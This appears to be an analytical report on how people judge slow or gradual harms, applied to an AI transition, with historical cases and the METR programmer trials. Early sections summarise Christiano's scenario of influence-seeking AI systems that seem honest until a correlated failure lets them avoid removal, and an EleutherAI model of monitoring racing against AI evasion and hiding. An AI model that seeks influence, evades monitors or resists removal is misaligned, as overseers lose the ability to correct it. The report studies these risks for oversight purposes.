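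Once such systems existed, people would struggle to find and remove them. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest and helpful, seeming honest and helpful would become the best way to gain influence. A watchdog has to understand the situation better than the system it watches. If people automated the watchdog because they could no longer keep up, its training might produce the same fault.

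In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems are useful and look harmless as long as people can recover from their failure. Years of good conduct would therefore barely help people tell them from trustworthy systems. Their incentives change once society can no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems go wrong together. He thinks such a failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, since that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems would fail, the disruption would push others into conditions unlike those they were trained on, and frightened people would make further mistakes. Afterwards, people would probably be unable to remove the powerful influence-seeking systems that remained.

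Control could also disappear without an obvious disaster. As police forces, ministries and armies automate, their leaders depend on machinery they do not understand. Military commanders might see no change in the formal chain of command until the day they give an order and it is not carried out. Any forceful response would then have to go through institutions with the same fault.

Christiano presents this as plausible but does not measure how common influence-seeking is. Barak's observation that current models' failures still relate to their tasks counts against it for now. Systems without aims of their own can also fail together. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models already support applications in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can affect every application that uses it. Separately developed models may also share weaknesses. Suppose three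 agencies' systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year about once in a million years, but if a single shared fault causes all the failures, this happens about once in a hundred years.

Reducing dependence in advance would limit the damage from either cause. Christiano expects this to be very expensive, which makes it hard to justify while everything still works.

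### Collingridge's dilemma and its remedy

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can change a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In Collingridge's example, carmakers in 1908 could easily have changed the car's design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution from millions of cars. By 1980 everyone could see the pollution, but whole cities depended on driving.

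More research at the start would only partly help. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a new technology become clear only as people deploy it, expand it and build it into the economy, which also makes it hard to change.

Collingridge argued that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, meaning they cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes because they do not know what the outcomes might be. He therefore did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, and said people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and costs little to undo. He equated preferring such decisions with choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open.

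According to Genus and Stirling, many small units leave more options than a few very large ones, and low fixed costs reduce the loss if a decision proves wrong. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and he applied these tests to nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, among other cases. AI development now shares several of these features. Training a leading model, for example, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Software is easier to change than a power station, and a developer can withdraw a model within a day, but its customers may need years before they can do without it.

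He also described a "hedging circle", in which planners create the need they are planning for. Electricity companies forecast high growth in demand and built large power stations just in case. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand rose as forecast. A government could do the same with AI if it expected machines to decide most benefit claims in ten years and so trained fewer caseworkers. By then, it would have too few caseworkers to decide the claims without the machines.

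Croy's main objection is that correctability is expensive. Developers cannot spend all their money on finding and fixing errors, and to decide how much to spend, they need some idea of how frequent and serious the errors will be. They cannot have this if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge claims. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring a kind of pollution that nobody had imagined. Croy adds that people want to keep the desirable options open, not the largest number, since every decision closes some and opens others. Identifying the desirable ones also takes foresight. Mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and when the need is urgent, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible but faster path may be better.

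Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what it will encounter. Croy replies that nobody builds a technology for the sake of flexibility, and that flexibility is worth its drawbacks only if the errors will probably be severe enough. He considers most technologies neither wholly unpredictable nor fully understood, and proposes a more modest rule that people should develop several alternatives while knowledge is scarce and make sure that some are easy to correct.

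Croy's objection is strong against correctability as a universal rule but weaker for AI in public services. People already know some of the ways these systems fail, and an agency can calculate fairly well what it would cost to keep trained staff in reserve, though it can't judge as well how likely it is to need them.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for current policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may establish ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The timing is worse than in Collingridge's example of the car, because the technology keeps changing while people study it. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to pass. Developers also hold much of the evidence, including their models' results on internal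 tests.

Tests before release can also miss faults, as they did with the sepsis tool. In an experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. Someone who relied on those scores would have learned of the problem only after the public had encountered it.

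### A model of monitoring against evasion

EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a mathematical model of this race in August 2026. The model covers only whether the AI systems that build new AI systems will keep helping people oversee them, not the whole transition.

The model divides AI labour into cooperative labour, which produces systems that are easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative labour, which produces systems that are harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself. Cooperative systems and human developers also produce some uncooperative behaviour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. The model assumes no leakage in the other direction. Human labour stays constant, so its influence shrinks as AI labour grows.

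People and cooperative systems build up a stock of monitoring methods, m, against a stock of evasion, e. Monitoring covers a proportion m/(m + e) of the uncooperative behaviour. The evasion stock grows because uncooperative systems develop ways to hide, and also because larger and faster systems are harder to follow even if none of them is hiding anything. Developers fix the problems they observe at a limited rate, so at any moment they have fixed a smaller proportion than they have observed. In each round of development,

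new uncooperative labour = (1 − proportion fixed) × (leakage + self-reproduction).

EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, so a fast takeoff and a slow one follow the same path at different speeds.

Developers' published tests suggest that models misbehave in about 2.5 percent of tasks. EleutherAI assumes that monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour, so it starts the uncooperative share at 5 percent. It estimates leakage at about 6 percent. With these central values and no change in policy, the uncooperative share rises to about 25 percent and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 percent as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

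Correction stops the uncooperative share from climbing to 100 percent. Without it, the uncooperative pool would copy itself in full and leakage would add to it. But as the uncooperative share grows, it leaves less labour for monitoring and produces more evasion. Solving the equations at the central values shows that monitoring covers only about a third of misbehaviour by the time the share levels off.

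Modest changes to the assumptions alter the result. Halving the leakage from AI labour keeps the share below 10 percent, and so does roughly tripling the monitoring effort. Developers would have to fix known problems about six times as fast to keep it below that level, and even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8 percent because developers can't fix problems that haven't been observed.

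EleutherAI also asked whether people could tell which path they were on. It ran 900 versions of the model with different assumptions, and 35 percent ended well, meaning the uncooperative share was below 10 percent. It then checked each version at parity, when AI labour contributes as much as human labour to building AI. Of the versions where observed misbehaviour at parity was no higher than today's, 60 percent ended well, compared with 29 percent of those where it was higher.

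These figures imply that observed misbehaviour has risen by parity in nearly nine tenths of the versions that end badly, but also in about two thirds of those that end well. As a warning sign, the rise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, hardly better than the inspector's complaints. A later check, when AI labour is five times human labour, works better. The chance of a good outcome is then 79 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today, and 22 percent if it is higher.

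Waiting for the more informative reading takes about a year at EleutherAI's central growth rate. Among the versions whose uncooperative share ends above 20 percent, the fastest quarter pass that level within about five months of parity, so the reading comes after the failure it was supposed to reveal. The slowest quarter take more than three years, so waiting would do little harm in those versions.

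Abrupt changes are easier to see than gradual ones. If a new generation of systems suddenly became much less cooperative, it would need time to develop ways of hiding this, so observed misbehaviour would rise before monitoring weakened. A smooth decline may not produce that rise. EleutherAI concludes that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every version of the model that ends well, it found one that ends badly with an observed record that never differs by more than two percentage points.

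The 25 percent figure deserves little confidence as a forecast. EleutherAI counts all observed misbehaviour as if it spread to later systems, though little of it does today. If only a tenth spread, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5 percent. EleutherAI's estimate of the share of misbehaviour that monitoring catches is based on experiments, with results from 30 to 90 percent, and on cybersecurity, where organisations detect about 43 percent of breaches themselves. EleutherAI also assumes, without strong grounds, that uncooperative systems are twice as effective at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring.

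Some of the model's simplifications probably make the outlook too pessimistic. For example, policy stays fixed, so nobody reacts to bad news by spending more on safety. Others may make it too optimistic, such as keeping leakage constant when it could rise as systems pursue broader goals. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary over time, the proportion of versions that ended well fell from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent, because a lucky period adds little lasting safety while an unlucky one may do permanent damage.

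One objection is that deceptive systems would make any such model useless by corrupting its data. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plainer account of the same work, contains a partial answer. Deception would first distort the observed rate of misbehaviour, but the speed at which misbehaviour spreads would be harder to disguise. Researchers could also retest old AI models with newer methods. If these find more misbehaviour in an unchanged model, the difference shows how much the older methods missed. EleutherAI finds this pattern in safety documents from the AI company Anthropic.

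Repeat tests produce results late, however. Developers could use them in time by having older, better-understood systems build new AI while researchers continue to study the latest ones. This would slow development somewhat but leave more time to correct problems.

### The cost of a false alarm

People could avoid acting too late by responding to every warning, but most warnings about an uncommon problem are false. Suppose 1,000 agencies are having trouble with AI, and misalignment is the cause in 100 of them. A government can freeze further automation at an agency for a year, which costs £1 million and prevents a £5 million loss if the system is misaligned. The table applies the inspector's two signals to these invented figures.

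| Policy | Misaligned cases frozen | Other cases frozen | Cost of freezes | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze every agency | 100 | 900 | £1,000 million | £500 million |
| Freeze where complaints rise | 60 | 450 | £510 million | £300 million |
| Freeze where the rarer signal appears | 30 | 27 | £57 million | £150 million |

Only the rarer signal is worth its cost, and it still misses 70 misaligned systems. If each undetected case cost £20 million instead of £5 million, freezing every agency would be the best of the three policies. Someone who expects a catastrophe therefore needs much less evidence before acting than someone who expects an expensive nuisance, so the two may disagree about what to do even if they agree about every signal.

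The calculation also depends on whether the damage could still be repaired later. If people could watch for another year and then repair it for £3 million, acting now at a cost of £1 million would make sense only if the chance of misalignment were above one in three. If the damage would become irreparable during that year and the loss would be £20 million, a chance above one in twenty would be enough.

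These calculations leave out some of the harms of acting too soon. Patients and claimants lose the benefits of a useful system during the freeze. Repeated false alarms would also make the public slower to accept a true one, which would lengthen the time to agreement. EleutherAI warns that a regulator able to halt all AI development would hold enormous power. EleutherAI's own model cannot be used to weigh such harms fairly, because it assumes that monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake.

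An early rule can also be based on the wrong measure. Some governments decide which models need extra safety measures by how much computing power was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which may make those rules less effective. Collingridge's test therefore applies to regulation as well as to technology. A freeze that expires, like the laws Williams recommends, does less harm than a permanent ban if it proves mistaken, provided that officials let it end.

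Croy's more modest rule suggests another way to limit both kinds of error. A government could automate nine out of ten benefits offices and keep human caseworkers in the tenth. It would give up about a tenth of the savings, but it would keep a basis for comparison and experienced staff who could train others if the automated offices had to change course.

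## How people judged earlier transitions and slow disasters while living through them

Historians can check how long people took to recognise past problems, while a mathematical model must rely on an assumed delay. US economists took a year to settle when the 2008 recession had begun. Britain banned asbestos a century after a factory inspector warned about it. Economic historians still disagree about what the Industrial Revolution did to workers' wages.

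### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Between about 1760 and 1850, machines took over much of the work that British people had done by hand. Nobody at the time calculated output per worker or average real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living), so writers on the economy relied on bread prices, wages in particular trades, the cost of poor relief and what they saw in the new factory towns.

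David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and Karl Marx all expected real wages to stay flat as capitalism developed. Ricardo and Malthus thought any rise in income would make the population grow until wages fell back to subsistence. Marx thought machines would replace workers, so employers would never have to pay more. Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

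Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that the pessimists were largely right about the years they had seen. Output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent, or less than 0.2 percent a year. Between 1800 and 1830, wages did not rise at all. Profits grew from about 20 percent of national income in the late 18th century to over 40 percent by the middle of the 19th. Between 1840 and 1900, however, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Engels described the stagnation well, but he published his book at about the time it ended, so wage forecasts based on the book would have been wrong for the rest of the century.

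Later scholars had far more data and still disagreed about how workers' living standards had changed. *Pessimism Perpetuated* (Feinstein, 1998) adjusted earnings for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life, and concluded that the average working-class family's living standard rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Among the optimists, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson calculated in 1983 that real wages had nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, according to UMass Dartmouth's *The Standard of Living Debate and the British Industrial Revolution* (2016). Gregory Clark later argued that workers' incomes had grown faster than output per head, which would make workers the main winners. Allen replied in *Pessimism preserved* with a new price index built from the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's, and got a result close to Feinstein's.

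Much of this dispute is about how to measure the cost of living. Suppose bread becomes 20 percent more expensive while everything else becomes 10 percent cheaper. If a family spends half of its budget on bread, its cost of living rises by 5 percent. If it spends a third, its cost of living does not change. Historians have to guess the budgets of families from two centuries ago, and a different guess can turn a small gain in living standards into no gain.

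Even if historians agreed about living costs, they could still disagree about who benefited. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers do not buy only what they make. If a weaver's wage rises by 10 percent, the price of cloth falls by 20 percent and the price of bread stays the same, she can buy 10 percent more bread, but her employer must sell 37.5 percent more cloth to pay her. On this view, real wages grew slowly more because necessities were expensive than because income shifted to capitalists.

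The two diagnoses point to different remedies, such as cheaper imported grain or a tax on profits. Allen suspects that wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846, were incidental. His model produces both the stagnation and the recovery without them, because new technology first raises the demand for capital and savings take decades to catch up. But the model's fit does not prove that the Corn Laws had no effect.

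Wages also do not measure everything that mattered to the people concerned. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* notes that unemployment, pollution, crowding and child labour could have outweighed a modest rise in average income. Parliament dealt with some of these harms without waiting for a verdict on the whole transition. In 1833 it limited children's working hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the law. Members who voted for the law only had to believe that young children should not work such long days.

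### Recessions

A recession can last for months before it is officially identified, even though governments now publish monthly economic figures, which should make a decline much easier to recognise. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when each recession began and ended. On 1 December 2008, the committee announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. By the time of the announcement, 12 of the recession's 18 months had passed.

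The figures had conflicted for most of that year. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), payroll employment had fallen every month since the peak. But GDP fell slightly at the end of 2007, rose in the first two quarters of 2008 and fell slightly in the third. Manufacturing and trade sales did not peak until June. Whether someone had reason to worry by the spring therefore depended on whether they trusted the employment figures or GDP.

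The committee also waits deliberately to avoid having to correct itself. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the delays for the six recessions since 1980. The committee announced the start of each recession (the peak) 4 to 12 months after it occurred, and the end (the trough) 8 to 21 months after. It has not changed any of these dates. Because of the delays, the recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun, and the recession of 2001 ended in the month of the announcement.

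Other economists recognised the 2008 recession only slightly sooner. In August, The Bond Buyer's *Professional forecasters see slower GDP growth* reported that forecasters still expected growth in both remaining quarters. By November, according to The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession*, they thought a recession had begun in April. That month, the finance magazine CFO reported a survey in which 96 percent of business economists agreed that a recession was under way. Half of them dated its start to around the turn of the year and more than a third to the summer.

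Policymakers had acted long before this consensus. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, and Congress approved tax rebates in February 2008. The Fed could easily reverse a rate cut that proved unnecessary, so it could act without much certainty. But these measures were far too small for the crisis that followed.

Forecasting a recession is harder than recognising one. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with what happened in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, counting any year in which output fell as a recession.

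| When economists made the forecast | Recessions they foresaw, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

Economies were in recession in 11.7 percent of all the years. When forecasters gave no warning in April of the year before, a recession followed 11.4 percent of the time, so the lack of a warning was almost no reassurance. Early warnings were much more informative, since 5 of 13 came true, but forecasters hardly ever gave them.

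An and colleagues consider whether economists fail to predict recessions because they lack information or because they lack incentive, since a forecaster may lose more by being wrong than she gains by being right. They lean somewhat towards a lack of information, because forecasters miss booms in much the same way. In both cases the forecasts start close to the average and move in the right direction, but in steps that are too small. Forecasters usually begin to lower their growth forecasts by the middle of the year before a recession, so they notice that something is changing but underestimate how much.

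### Asbestos and leaded petrol

People can wait decades for evidence that a material is toxic. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, dates the first warning about asbestos to 1898, when Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles were jagged like glass. A year later, a London doctor examined a man with diseased lungs who said he was the only one still alive of the ten people working in his workroom when he started. A government inquiry heard about him in 1906. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

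By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930, a study commissioned by the British government found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 percent of employees with at least 20 years' service. Britain introduced regulations in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. In 1955, researchers established that asbestos also caused lung cancer, and in 1960 that it caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Britain announced a complete ban in 1998.

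These diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure. By the time researchers could show that the dust levels of 20 years earlier had killed people, factories had become cleaner, and managers could say that the new levels were safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 years, so the industry could repeat the claim in every decade. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". They also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy", in which workers cited the healthy retired colleagues at the annual party as evidence that the factory was safe, overlooking those who had died. The Social Security Administration's survey has the same weakness because it covered only callers who had reached an employee.

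Ignorance explains only part of the delay. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that there would be 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of them. According to the agency's later chapter, *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, the agency had concluded that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in its cases than a lack of trusted information.

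The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes the case of leaded petrol. In October 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the new additive. The deaths drew wide attention, and several American cities stopped sales of leaded petrol. In 1925, public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the whole population. A federal committee then examined about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, found no good grounds for a ban and recommended further study. For the next 40 years, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research.

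After workers died from sudden lead poisoning in 1924, companies heeded the warning and made their plants safer. But people let the slower poisoning of the general public continue for half a century. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

### How warnings become routine

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that most disasters followed an "incubation period" in which people missed or misunderstood a growing number of events that contradicted their beliefs about a danger. In October 1966, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses in the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Heaps there had slid before, and a local council engineer had warned the National Coal Board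 about the danger to the school in 1963.

Turner attributes such inaction to ordinary habits. Organisations dismiss complaints from outsiders because they assume outsiders know less. People also deal with a "decoy", a related but different problem, and believe they have removed the danger. At Aberfan, some residents blamed very wet waste, and efforts to deal with it drew attention away from the stability of the heap. In the asbestos case, Lucy Deane was an outsider to medicine, and cleaner factory air drew attention away from the builders and insulation workers who were breathing the most dust.

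In Turner's account, a sudden event ends the incubation period and forces people to revise their beliefs. Asbestos never caused such an event, because its victims died one at a time, many years after they breathed the dust. A gradual failure of the AI transition might not cause one either.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA noticed and investigated damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, yet came to accept it. The design allowed for no damage. When hot gas eroded a seal on the second flight, in 1981, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety and approved further flights. That decision gave them a precedent when it happened again. They gradually accepted more damage, until the seals failed in cold weather in January 1986 and seven astronauts died.

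Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance". She found that managers and engineers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience would not have prevented the accident. The 24 successful flights before Challenger were evidence that the seals were safe, but weaker evidence than they appeared. Even if the seals had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 38 percent.

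Turner and Vaughan both worked backwards from disasters, which makes the important warnings easy to pick out. Organisations that never suffer a disaster also have records of ignored complaints and tolerated faults, and nobody knows how many incubation periods end harmlessly.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: saccharin, food irradiation, a disease of maize and the 1976 swine flu campaign, in which the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Some people died as a result of the campaign. About a third of the 88 risks turned out to be real, and the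 evidence on another third remained unsettled.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to an earlier version of their count because it labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". The count also leaves out alarms that governments did not act on, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, although that claim frightened many parents. The count is good evidence that critics call regulation needless too readily, but it does not measure how often warnings in general are false.

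### Why people acted in time on ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit the gases 13 years later, in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, according to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* by IGSD, an environmental policy institute.

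Molina and Rowland had identified a cause before anyone saw the damage, so other scientists knew what to look for. Ozone is also a single quantity that instruments can measure directly. British scientists had been measuring it in Antarctica since the 1950s, before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1985 they reported that springtime ozone had fallen by more than a third. NASA satellites had recorded the same drop, but software had flagged the readings as possible errors, and scientists were still checking them when the British results appeared.

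Governments signed the treaty before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. They could agree because the first step only required developed countries to cut CFC production roughly in half by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, they tightened this to a complete phase-out. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Collingridge's dilemma was milder than it had been for the car because substitutes let people keep their refrigerators. But substitutes were not enough by themselves. Most uses of asbestos had them by the 1970s, and Gee and Greenberg describe how industry cartels slowed their spread.

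Joe Farman, who led the British team in Antarctica, attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes the layer as on its way to recovery, but scientists do not expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

### Whether democracy is declining

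Democratic backsliding is a gradual weakening of democracy, usually by an elected government that pressures courts, the press or its opponents. Citizens can often read about each step in a newspaper. Even so, political scientists disagree about whether democracy has declined around the world since the early 2010s.

Many reports of democratic decline rest on expert judgement. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), for example, asks several thousand experts to rate features such as the independence of judges. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with indicators that require less judgement, including how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They reason that leaders undermine democracy largely to stay in power, so ruling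 parties should have been winning more often if backsliding were widespread and effective, but they found no such increase.

Little and Meng suggest that experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because there was so much news about democratic backsliding. They do not claim to have shown that democracy is healthy. It could be declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but they think the existing evidence does not justify that conclusion.

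Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, many of them from V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the countable indicators miss much of what democracy involves and also depend on judgement. They also disputed that growing pessimism among experts could explain the decline. Michael Miller argued in *How Little and Meng's Objective Approach Fails in Democracies* (2024) that the method performs poorly in democracies.

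From 2015, Poland's government brought the constitutional court and public television under political control, and expert ratings of Polish democracy fell sharply. In 2023 it lost its majority in an election and left office. By Little and Meng's main test, this is a sign of health, because voters could still remove their rulers. But the election was less fair than earlier ones, and the next government struggled to undo the changes to the courts. Ruling parties may also weaken institutions because they fear losing. If so, they could lose as often as before even while democracy declined.

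The world average also depends on how countries are weighted. A decline in India changes it a great deal if countries are weighted by population, but very little if they all count equally. The countable indicators protect against a change of mood among experts, but they can show a decline late because elections happen only every few years.

### Where the comparisons with AI hold and fail

The latency lacuna also applies to AI, though the delays are shorter. By the time researchers have studied how a model affects its users, its developer has often replaced it and can say that the new one is better. An AI accident could also lead to the same result as the deaths of 1924, with developers fixing the fault that caused it while a slower harm continues.

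Democratic backsliding is the closest comparison for an AI system that behaves differently under inspection, because politicians, unlike asbestos fibres or rubber seals, react to being measured. If foreign observers concentrate on election day, a politician can run an orderly election and put pressure on judges instead. Experts on democracy have to allow for this but have not agreed on how.

Historians of wages also had the advantage of records that were independent of the new technology. They worked from account books and price lists that clerks had kept for other reasons. People may lose this advantage during an AI transition. If AI systems write most of an institution's records, a later investigator will have fewer independent sources to compare them with.

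In other ways AI is easier to study than any of these cases. Doctors could not compare the same worker with and without asbestos exposure, but researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times and change one condition at a time. They may therefore find in days a problem that would have taken decades to find in an asbestos factory. These experiments can test a model's behaviour but not its effect on a society, because nobody can rerun a country's labour market. There is also no single measure, like ozone, that would directly show a loss of steering. It would probably appear in many partial and conflicting figures, as the 2008 recession did.

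The historical cases are not a fair sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how long people would typically take to recognise problems in an AI-driven transition. Historians cannot write about declines that nobody ever identified, so the record makes people look quicker to notice problems than they are. Historians also rarely write about faults that an engineer noticed and repaired within a week, which has the opposite effect.

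## Experiments on how well people judge AI's work and slow change

Experimenters can avoid the gaps in the historical record by setting problems they know the answers to and counting how many people get them right. Most of these experiments are short and test people one at a time, whereas people in a society can share what they notice, take measurements and check one another's claims. The results are therefore better evidence of the mistakes individuals make than of how many of those mistakes a society would correct.

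### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who work on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the tasks took two hours on average.

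Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20 percent. The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, who predicted average savings of 39 and 38 percent respectively, further off than the programmers' own forecast.

The slowdown result applies to the AI tools of early 2025 and to programmers who already knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings or later models. The misjudgement matters more for this report than the slowdown, because better tools do not necessarily make people better at judging what those tools do for them.

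The programmers reported their own hours for every task, and the 19 percent figure comes from those reports. They misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI, which they could not observe. A programmer who spends 119 minutes on a task and believes that AI saved her 20 percent must think it would otherwise have taken about 149 minutes, when the trial suggests 100. Each programmer also completed only about 15 tasks, of very different lengths, so a difference of this size would be hard for them to notice. The researchers found it by pooling all 246 tasks and adjusting for difficulty, and even then the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent slower.

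In other ways the programmers judged well. Their forecasts of how long each job would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew roughly which jobs would be long. They also rejected more than half of the code the AI wrote, and most reported making major changes to what they kept. People can evidently catch many of a system's individual mistakes and still be wrong about whether it helps overall. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and sitting idle. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it also seemed quicker.

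In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the participants were still learning to use the AI tools. More than half had never used Cursor, the code editor that most of them worked with in the trial, and the only one with over 50 hours of practice worked faster with AI. Nate Rush replied that earlier studies had found gains among programmers who had no more experience. He added that people who use AI heavily may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful even if it had not improved. Willison's theory might explain the slowdown, but the participants still wrongly believed that AI was saving them time.

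A trial of sixteen programmers cannot show how an entire profession would judge its tools over several years, let alone how a public would judge a transition. It is, however, an example of how a society can correct a shared mistake. Within weeks of the period it had studied, METR published figures that contradicted users and experts, and critics immediately began to argue about them. But this correction depended on tasks with a clear end and on people willing to do half of them without AI.

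### A control group that shrank

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first trial. The programmers completed more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
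| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals are consistent with no change. METR still thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of what programmers said in interviews. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

The main difficulty was that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some people. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others submitted tasks but left them unfinished if they had to work without AI, and one programmer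 finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. People who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken them.

A trial can miss most of a real benefit if programmers hold back tasks. Suppose AI cuts five of a programmer's ten tasks from 100 minutes each to 40 and lengthens the other five from 100 to 110. Overall, it saves her 25 percent of her time. If she withholds four of the five tasks that it speeds up, the trial will show a saving of less than 2 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, though they would probably notice a difference as large as 2 hours versus 20.

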